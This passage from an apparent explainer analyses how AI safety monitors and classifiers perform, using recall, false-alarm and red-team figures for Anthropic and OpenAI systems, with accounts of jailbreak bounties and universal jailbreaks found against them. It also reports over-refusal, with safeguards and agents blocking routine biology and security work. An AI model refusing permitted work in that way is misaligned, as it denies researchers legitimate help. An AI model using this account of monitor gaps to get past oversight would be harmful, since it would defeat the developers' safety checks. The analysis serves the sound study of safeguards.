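The probe's logit therefore still affects the decision after the probe has escalated an exchange. Suppose the system blocks when the final logit is above 0, and the probe's logit is 3. If the classifier's logit is −2, the final logit is 0.75 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the classifier's logit is −5, the final logit is −0.6 and the system allows the exchange.

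Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with the earlier ones. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to Anthropic's older design with separate classifiers, not relative to the compute needed to run Claude.

| System | Relative computing cost | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
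| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs about one-eighth as much as the cascade and about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. In the 2025 paper, separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. If that figure also holds for the version in the table, the final system adds less than 1%.

The team ran the final system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which recorded verdicts without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of all exchanges, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The flags include any real attacks, so 0.05% is not the false-positive rate.

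Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement when they compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, a more than sevenfold drop. Their own rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one. These small differences may not mean much, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. The reduction in compute is much clearer than any reduction in flags.

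### Stricter settings for stronger models

Companies can make filters stricter or looser without retraining the guarded model, so they can offer one model under several sets of rules. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has strict filters, while for Claude Mythos 5 Anthropic lifted some of them for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

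According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they do, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A researcher whose harmless question triggers a filter still gets a reply, so Anthropic can make the filters stricter than it could if they blocked every flagged question.

Five percent is a hundred times 0.05%, but the two are not directly comparable because the first is an upper limit for whole sessions, which can include many exchanges, and the second is a share of individual exchanges. The filters may also cover different subjects. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned Fable's filters conservatively, and it soon relaxed some of them. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by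 about 85% but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company continued to block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity requests because of the model's greater hacking ability. The filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those around Claude Opus 5. Version 5.2 keeps the names Fable and Mythos, and organisations doing biomedical research can now also apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

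OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Users can easily retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### Multiplying the layers

The GPT-5 figures can illustrate how much protection the layers give together. gpt-5-thinking responded unsafely to 7.9% of the red-teamers' prompts. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% on a separate set of difficult cases, so it missed 16.2%. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail. If their failures were independent, this would happen for

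0.079 × 0.162 ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3% of the prompts.

Two safeguards that each fail fairly often on hard cases would then let through only about one prompt in 78.

This assumes that the reasoning monitor reads everything. In fact, it reads only what the topic classifier passes on, so both have to flag a harmful item before the system blocks it. Their recalls therefore multiply:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804, or about 80%.

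The two-tier filter would miss about 20% of harmful items rather than 16%, and the share of hard prompts getting past both the model and the filter would rise to about 1.5%. Adding a safeguard reduces misses if it can block on its own, but increases them if it has to approve every block. Companies accept lower recall because the topic classifier saves so much computing.

These results are only illustrative, because OpenAI used a different test set for each safeguard. For instance, the topic classifier's recall covers all conversations about biology, not just harmful ones.

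It is also doubtful that the model and the monitor fail independently, because a prompt that is hard for the model to recognise as dangerous may be hard for the monitor too. If the monitor missed half of the model's unsafe answers, the combined failure rate would be about 4%, three times the first estimate. If it missed all of them, the rate would stay at the model's own 7.9%.

Correlation between the two tiers' misses makes little difference to their combined recall. Because the topic classifier misses only 4%, combined recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8% even in the extreme cases. Correlation would help, since the more the tiers' misses overlap, the fewer items are missed in total.

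#### Evidence on whether the layers fail together

OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but it has not published a measurement of the correlation. Tests of GPT-5 provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples of jailbreaks that had worked on the model and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. This suggests that the monitor does not share most of the model's weaknesses, though the sample is small and covers only six types of jailbreak.

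Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers of different sizes did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. The probe apparently picks up signals in the guarded model's activations that the separate classifiers miss in the text.

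Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped considerably more attacks than either did alone, whereas combining the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

The finding supports combining different kinds of monitor, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. The correlation was lower but not zero, and it describes how the classifiers ranked all the attempts rather than which ones they missed. The 1.3% estimate also depends on how closely the classifiers' mistakes match failures in Claude's own refusals, which the team did not measure.

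Layers can also fail because of software bugs, which Cunningham and colleagues found during development could let attacks through however good the classifier was. A fault in shared software could disable several filters at once, leaving only the guarded model's refusals as protection.

For some requests, the monitor is the only layer of protection even when everything works as intended. If Astra's training allows a kind of dual-use help that only the monitor blocks, Astra will not refuse the requests the monitor misses. The failure rate for such requests is the monitor's miss rate, which would be about 20% if the GPT-5 figures applied.

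## Measuring recall and false alarms on fixed test sets

Any estimate of how well layered safeguards work depends on measured recall, which depends heavily on which conversations a developer tests. Most published figures come from fixed test sets. The developer collects conversations, labels each one as harmful or harmless, runs the monitor on them once and counts the errors.

### The 309 conversations behind 98.7%

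The best-known figure is for the biology monitor that OpenAI announced with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Red-teamers worked for about 1,000 hours and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe, or roughly one every three hours. OpenAI then simulated what the monitor would have done with these conversations. It missed 4, so its recall was

305 / 309 ≈ 98.7%.

With so few misses, chance has a large effect on the measured recall. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.7% to 99.6%, which corresponds to miss rates from 3.3% down to 0.35%, a ninefold difference. On average, a monitor with the lowest recall in this interval would miss about ten such conversations in 309, and one with the highest would miss about one.

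This calculation treats the conversations as independent. Red-teamers tend to reuse a technique once it works, so many of the 309 may be variations on a few attacks, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

OpenAI's goal was much higher than 98.7%. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough, and that the company needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

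A test of this size could not show that a monitor is nearly perfect. If a monitor makes no mistakes on n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Even a perfect score on 309 conversations would be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 1%. To show that a monitor misses fewer than one in 100,000, OpenAI would have to test it on about 300,000 unsafe conversations without a single miss. At the red-teamers' pace, collecting that many would take almost a million hours.

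### What the test left out

CADE's news summary *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* misinterpreted the test when it reported that the monitor "successfully blocked 98.7% of risky prompts".

OpenAI counted conversations, and a conversation can give a monitor several chances to catch a harmful reply. If a conversation contains four harmful replies and the monitor has a 70% chance of catching each one, with independent errors, it will catch at least one in 99.2% of such conversations (1 − 0.3⁴). A monitor can therefore have high recall for conversations and much lower recall for single messages. OpenAI did not explain how it counted conversations in which the monitor reacted only after some harmful text had appeared.

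The 309 conversations are also a small and unusual sample of risky use. Red-teamers flagged them as unsafe, presumably because the model had given some dangerous help. Testing on them makes sense for a backup safeguard, which matters most when the model fails to refuse. But the models refuse many risky prompts without the monitor, so the monitor's recall doesn't measure the share of risky prompts that the whole system stops.

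Some harmful conversations may be missing from the test set because the red-teamers did not recognise them as harmful. The monitor may well miss an answer that looks harmless to a specialist, so leaving out these conversations would make the measured recall too high.

OpenAI applied the monitor to finished conversations, so it blocked no one during the test and the red-teamers had no chance to try again after a block. Both OpenAI and CADE mentioned this limitation.

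The figure also includes no harmless conversations, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The monitor caught nearly all of one set of unsafe conversations, but OpenAI published no precision or false-positive rate for it, so the result doesn't show how well it could tell unsafe conversations from safe ones.

### A harder test with a lower score

OpenAI published more detailed results for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It reprinted them in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which used the same monitors.

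| Monitor | What it had to distinguish | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | High-risk biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | 0.730 |

The reasoning monitor's score fell from 98.7% to 83.8% on the second test set, but OpenAI built that set to be difficult, so the fall does not necessarily mean the monitor had become worse. The set included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use.

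An improved monitor can score lower on a test made only of old misses than the previous version scored on the full set. Suppose a new version of the April monitor caught the same 305 conversations and three of the four that the old version missed. Its recall on all 309 would rise from 98.7% to 99.7%. If OpenAI tested it only on the four old misses, its recall would be 75%, and the old version's would be zero.

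Borderline cases also lower scores, because specialists do not always agree about where high-risk biology begins. The monitor can be marked wrong for a judgement that some specialists would defend.

The results do not show that the monitor improved, either. OpenAI would have to run both versions on the same conversations to find out, and it has not published such a comparison. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* concludes from these results and those for the model's training that both safeguards are "moderately robust". That reasonably describes how they handled the test cases, but the 84% figure does not estimate the share of real attacks that the monitor would catch.

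#### Why precision does not give the false-positive rate

About 65 of every 100 cases that the reasoning monitor flagged were high-risk. OpenAI did not publish how many of the test cases were high-risk, so readers can't calculate what share of the other cases the monitor flagged. The table shows two possible breakdowns of a 1,000-case set, both consistent with the published recall and precision.

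| Harmful cases in the set | Correct flags | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 419 | 229 | 46% |
| 200 | 168 | 91 | 11% |

Neither rate would apply to ordinary conversations, because the harmless test cases were about biology and some were deliberately close to the boundary.

OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both monitors, which presumably means that they run without a technical failure at least that often. Up to one in 1,000 items could still go unchecked, a hundred times the rate that Heidecke called insufficient.

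### Later results

In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity biology jailbreak from its expert testing. OpenAI had used the same findings to check the safeguards' coverage before release. The result is good evidence that those attacks no longer worked, but it is a poor estimate of recall on new ones.

To test its monitor for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of harmful behaviour that the company had not seen in real traffic. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the test cases. The reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

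OpenAI also tested Astra's topic classifiers and reasoning monitor as one system, so that misses by either would count.

Fixed sets become less useful as developers improve their systems against them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of the test cases. New conversations from red-teamers or real users help prevent this but make scores harder to compare from year to year.

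#### BioTIER measures both kinds of error

An outside test shows more clearly what changed between two of OpenAI's models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes biology prompts that models should refuse for everyone, 149 dual-use prompts that they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless prompts that they should always answer, including some close to risky subjects. SecureBio has used BioTIER to compare 52 models from 10 developers.

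The system card for Astra includes SecureBio's results for two OpenAI models with their safeguards in place.

| System | Refusals when it should refuse | Refusals when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's system refused more of the risky requests, but also more of the harmless ones. It may have become better at telling them apart, or just stricter.

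Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, offers a rough way to separate the two:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ means a system separates harmful from harmless prompts better, whatever its threshold.

- For Sol, d′ ≈ 0.42 − (−2.33) = 2.75.
- For Astra, d′ ≈ 0.95 − (−1.67) = 2.62.

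By this measure, the two systems distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, and Astra's is stricter. The formula assumes that a system gives each prompt a single score and that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. These assumptions are doubtful for a combination of refusals and filters. The sample is also small. If SecureBio used all 144 harmless prompts, the difference in false alarms is about five prompts. Still, the rise from 66.2% to 82.9% does not by itself show that Astra's stricter safeguards also produced more false alarms.

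The refusal rates also don't measure how dangerous the remaining answers were. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that non-refusals can differ considerably in risk.

### Calibration on ordinary conversations

Comparing two monitors is easier if they make one kind of error equally often. Cunningham and colleagues arranged this with the public WildChat conversations, in three steps:

1. They ran each classifier on WildChat conversations and recorded the scores.
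2. They set its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations. In a sample of 10,000, this would mean flagging the ten with the highest scores.
3. They kept the threshold fixed and tested the classifier on a separate collection of attacks.

Suppose one classifier catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of WildChat, while another catches 88% and flags 0.1%. If the developer raises the first classifier's threshold until it also flags 0.1%, its recall might fall to 80%. The second classifier would then be the better choice for a company that can tolerate only that many false alarms.

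The roughly 7,000 exchanges in the third step came from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This matters because red-teamers have habits, and a classifier trained on someone's old attacks may recognise that person's new ones.

The linear probe's recall was probably lower than the 98.6% implied by its 1.4% attack success rate, so that rate doesn't show that the probe was about as good as OpenAI's April 2025 monitor. OpenAI's 309 conversations were all unsafe, whereas the 7,000 exchanges apparently include attempts that got no harmful answer, which count as failed attacks even if the probe did nothing. If, say, 20% of the attempts had produced harmful answers, successes in 1.4% of all attempts would mean that the probe missed 7% of the harmful ones, giving it a recall of 93%.

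The team also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even if some harmful text had already appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

#### When calibration does not carry over

Two classifiers with equal flag rates on WildChat may flag other traffic at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older pair of classifiers and their first exchange classifier to a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but the older pair flagged nearly twice as much real traffic. The classifiers guarded different models, and differences between those models' users may explain part of the gap.

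Equal averages can also hide differences between topics, such as the probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests. To learn how often its filter will interrupt biologists, a company has to test it on biologists' questions as well as general conversations.

### Ten harmful prompts in a million

False alarms can greatly outnumber correct flags even when a monitor rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, 10 of which are seriously harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest published system flagged.

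| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.8 | 500 | 509.8 |
| Let through | 0.2 | 999,490 | 999,490.2 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The fractions are averages over many batches of a million prompts. Precision is

9.8 / (9.8 + 500) ≈ 1.9%,

so about 98% of the flagged prompts are harmless.

For any recall r, false-positive rate f and share of harmful prompts h, the formula is

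precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h)).

Raising recall to 100% would catch only 0.2 more harmful prompts in this example, and precision would stay at about 2%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless prompt in 100,000.

The figure of 10 harmful prompts is invented. Precision would fall to about 0.2% if only one prompt in a million were harmful, and rise to nearly 50% if 500 were. The 64.7% precision in OpenAI's difficult test is therefore almost no guide to precision in ordinary use, where harmful conversations are presumably much rarer.

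A false-positive rate of 0.05% means one mistaken flag for every 2,000 harmless prompts, which most users would never notice. But false alarms are not spread evenly across users. In a million harmless prompts, this rate produces 500 false alarms. If 1% of those prompts concern biology and all 500 false alarms are among them, the monitor wrongly flags about 5% of biology prompts. A biologist who asks 40 questions a day would then get about two false alarms a day.

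### Biologists and security researchers

Tests and personal accounts both indicate that specialists have this problem. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared how AI agents handled 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like real research but concealed a biological hazard. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks.

LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. Many refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones, so on these tasks their refusals were no better than random refusals at the same rate, and sometimes worse.

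The hazards were deliberately well hidden, so these systems would probably do better with openly dangerous requests. The results also cover whole systems, including the models' own refusals. LatchBio explains in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that outsiders usually see only that a request failed and have little way to tell which safeguard stopped it. For that study, the company therefore tested input classifiers by themselves, on 33 hazardous tasks and 40 routine ones.

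Two researchers describe how such blocks affected their work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a doctoral student who has worked in immunology for five years complains that half of their work is limited. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* describes an attempt to answer the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a dangerous viral disease. The researcher explored using ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help design part of a vaccine, and writes that safeguards against biological harm also restricted this work.

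Teachers and students seem to run into the filters too. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the commentator Cremieux writes that Claude Fable 5's original safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.7 Classifiers Are Silently Terminating Biology and Cybersecurity Conversations* describes filters that end conversations with security researchers, virologists and biology teachers without explanation.

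These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because people who have no trouble rarely write about it. Cremieux is also arguing against strict biology safeguards. But Anthropic later reduced Fable 5's biology blocks, which suggests that it also considered many of them unnecessary.

#### Blocks that follow the rules

Some of these blocks follow the monitor's rules. When a monitor uses OpenAI's taxonomy and blocks detailed help with vaccine research, a test based on the same rules will count the block as correct. Lowering the false-positive rate would not help the researcher, who would need OpenAI to change the rule or make an exception.

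The clearest measurements of how much legitimate work such rules prevent come from cybersecurity. Security researchers often build a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a weakness is real, to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Attackers can use the same program to break in. OpenAI gave its models defensive tasks under the standard safeguards and again under Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for vetted defenders.

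| Model and setting | Proof-of-concept exploits completed | Cyber red-teaming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

Astra can clearly do most of this work, so nearly all of the missing exploits are due to the standard safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of these refusals are probably deliberate, because OpenAI does not want to give everyone a tool for breaking into computers, even if many of the people who ask for it are defenders.

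### Trusted access for vetted users

OpenAI's main remedy is to check who its users are and apply looser restrictions to those it trusts. The same question about a virus is less likely to be part of an attack if it comes from an established vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, and a single threshold or rule for everyone doesn't account for this difference.

In the example of a million prompts, suppose vetted researchers sent 400 of the 500 harmless prompts that the monitor flagged. If OpenAI let them receive the answers, 100 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from about 2% to 9% with no change to the monitor. This assumes that none of the harmful prompts came from vetted users.

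When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was building a special access programme for life scientists and planned to consider each applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. By July 2026, this had become Trusted Access for Biology Research, which gives vetted organisations detailed dual-use help. These organisations are still monitored.

The biology programme is for organisations, while qualified individuals can also apply to the cybersecurity programme by verifying their identity. The biology programme's restriction may be a serious obstacle for researchers like the immunology student, who uses a personal account that a university department pays for. A small laboratory may also find it harder than a large company to document its security controls.

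OpenAI consulted an advisory group of security specialists on where GPT-5.5's safeguards might interfere with legitimate defensive work. The advisers suggested adjusting the rules to the work as well as the user. They recommended keeping many kinds of vulnerability research generally available if users work on their own systems, on open-source software or in a laboratory, and if the output is limited to defensive material, such as a patch or a test that reproduces a crash. They thought some more advanced work should be available only to verified defenders.

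Such rules could prevent many false alarms, but a monitor often cannot determine who owns the system under test. An attacker can claim to own it, so the company may still need to verify the user.

Vetting creates its own risks, because an attacker may steal a trusted account or a member of a vetted organisation may misuse one. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and it restricts access in places it considers high-risk. It also still limits what trusted users can do. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work.

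### Review and partial answers

Companies can also make false alarms less disruptive, and greatly improve precision, by giving flagged prompts a second check instead of refusing them. Suppose the roughly 510 flagged prompts in the earlier example go to another monitor, which catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the second monitor will flag about 9.3 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. Precision will rise from 2% to about 48%, while recall will fall from 98% to 93%. In practice, the improvement will be smaller if both monitors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless prompts.

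People could not review every flag at a large company. At a billion prompts a day, the first monitor in the example would produce about 510,000 flags, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 42,000 hours a day. OpenAI therefore starts with automated review and brings in people when needed. It blocks the answer before this review, so the review helps decide what happens to the account but does not prevent the block.

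Repeated flags on an account can help reviewers find attackers, but a virologist doing legitimate research may trigger many flags too. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Another option is to answer only part of the question, as GPT-5 does with its safe completions. OpenAI found that this made its answers safer and more helpful overall than those of o3. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less severe.

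Partial answers make false alarms harder to count. If a biologist asks why a harmless bacterium has stopped growing and receives a correct but general explanation of bacterial growth, a test that counts only blocks records no false alarm, even though the biologist still cannot fix the experiment. BioTIER handles this better because it also counts answers that avoid the substance of the question as refusals.

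## What red-teamers who adapt have found

A fixed test set tests a monitor once on attacks written in advance. In a live campaign, red-teamers attack the whole filtered system, see what it blocks and change their approach. Such a campaign measures how much work it takes to get past the filters, which can be small even when recall is high.

OpenAI's monitor missed about 1.3% of the conversations in its April 2025 test. At that rate, 50 independent tries would give an attacker a 48% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.987⁵⁰).

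Real tries are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. If the classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, sending that prompt 50 times leaves the chance of getting through at 1.3%. But if the attacker learns enough from each block to raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points each time, the chance of getting through within 50 tries rises to about 85%. Recall is also an average over many attacks, so it can overstate the protection against an attacker who uses the one that works best.

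### Measures of an attacker's effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often reports how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) used this measure throughout but called it "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attackers' skill, and it usually covers only those who succeeded. If one person breaks a system in 30 hours and fifty others give up, reporting 30 hours leaves out most of the effort.

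In a large red-teaming campaign, a company can divide the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to account for differences in size between campaigns. But a script can send thousands of nearly identical prompts, which lowers the rate without making the system any safer.

Both measures need a definition of success. Anthropic gives all participants the same list of harmful questions and counts how many a single attack can get the model to answer. It also checks how detailed the answers are, because an answer can appear to comply without containing anything useful. Cunningham and colleagues had language models compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards, as in Anthropic's automated test. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as many points on a checklist as the unguarded model's answer.

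Detail matters because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and it answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. When they put the same questions through two attacks that had got past older classifiers, the score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's usefulness. The first removed much less, and the team expects attackers to find attacks that reduce it even less.

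In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

The total sets a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do gets level 0, no matter how many tasks it works on.

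The severity of a jailbreak can therefore fall over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

### The first bug bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, offering outsiders money for weaknesses they reported. Sharma and colleagues report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months. Everyone was given the same ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, for which Anthropic had offered up to $15,000.

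Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of red-teaming rules out only fairly easy ones. If discoveries came at a steady average rate, this result would give 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 1,000 hours of such work on average. The prototype was also far too strict for everyday use.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a newer version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The demonstration used eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

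Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to make substantial changes for some questions. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

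The universal jailbreak found in the demonstration doesn't show that the newer classifiers were weaker than the prototype. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour campaign will find none about 44% of the time. The demonstration also had fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to learn that, which is slow and difficult.

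The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it properly would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weaknesses. In ordinary use, Anthropic could update the classifiers during an attack and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

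### Four classifier systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar campaigns against four of Anthropic's classifier arrangements. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a universal jailbreak when it got such answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | Reported hours per discovery |
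|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 27 on average for the four universal jailbreaks |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 100 for the one universal jailbreak |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 33 on average, none universal |
| Probe with classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 30, not universal |

The rate of findings per query fell by 73% from the first system to the last, but the last system's rate is based on a single finding in 198,000 queries. At the first system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The campaign is therefore too small to establish that the last system is better than the first.

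The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the old and new systems were equally strong, a difference this large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This supports the change to reading prompts and answers together, which all three newer systems do, but it is little evidence of which one is best.

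The campaigns also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Before testing the cascade, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants the old questions with their checklists. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be better than the table suggests. But the team also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Someone with an attack that worked on only six questions may have had less reason to report it, which would make the later systems look stronger than they were.

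The discovery times are even harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first discovery took longest on the newest system, at 30 hours. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The 30 hours are also one person's own estimate. According to the team's logs, participants spent a total of about 1,736 hours on that system.

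A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Bounty participants found none for the cascade in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and do not say how many the experts found or how long they took. The paper reports no universal jailbreak of the newest system, but that system received about a third as many bounty queries as the cascade.

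### The campaigns against GPT-5

The success rate in OpenAI's campaigns depends heavily on what counts as a success. The 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 over ten days spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI found that most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but only 3, or one every 127 hours, had specific information of practical use for developing a biological weapon. OpenAI also concluded that its monitor would have blocked all 3, so none would have succeeded against the complete system.

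The last of these figures is the least certain. If the monitor "would have" blocked the 3 attacks, the biologists presumably didn't encounter those blocks during the campaign and had no reason to look for a way around them. The 46 reports are also not independent, because participants discussed their discoveries in a shared chat and built on them.

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, collected many more attempts. Its participants submitted 277 successful jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts (0.98%). This rate isn't directly comparable to the rate of high-risk findings for Anthropic's newest system, although it is nearly 2,000 times as high. Anthropic required a single attack to get answers to at least six of eight questions, and it tested the filters and the model together. OpenAI checked afterwards whether its monitor would have stopped the jailbreaks that succeeded in Gray Swan's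 testing.

The monitor would have blocked all 58 genuine jailbreaks in the sample of 60, but it could still miss up to about 5% of such attacks, or around 14 of the 277. The sample had ten examples from each of six groups of similar jailbreaks. The groups probably differed in size, and ten examples from the largest may not represent its more unusual members well.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours over a week attacking GPT-5. It found only one possible way past the entire system, and that attack made the answers much worse. Another jailbreak worked on many kinds of request but got past only some of the layers. OpenAI says using this jailbreak would have triggered action against the account.

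AISI's testers found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and they had inside information about the monitor. Their other jailbreaks defeated the model's refusals without making it less capable, but the monitor flagged the output. OpenAI argues that developing the complete jailbreak would have set off many flags and eventually led to a ban. This is plausible if the attacker develops it on a single account, but less reassuring if someone else obtains the finished jailbreak, because most of the flags would have come from the failed attempts.

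### Rising effort and the results from 2026

AISI has tested models from most of the leading companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to Davies, it took about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, both for biological misuse. An attack that was already public worked on the first model. Much of the increase may therefore be because the newer safeguards withstood known attacks and the experts had to develop a new one.

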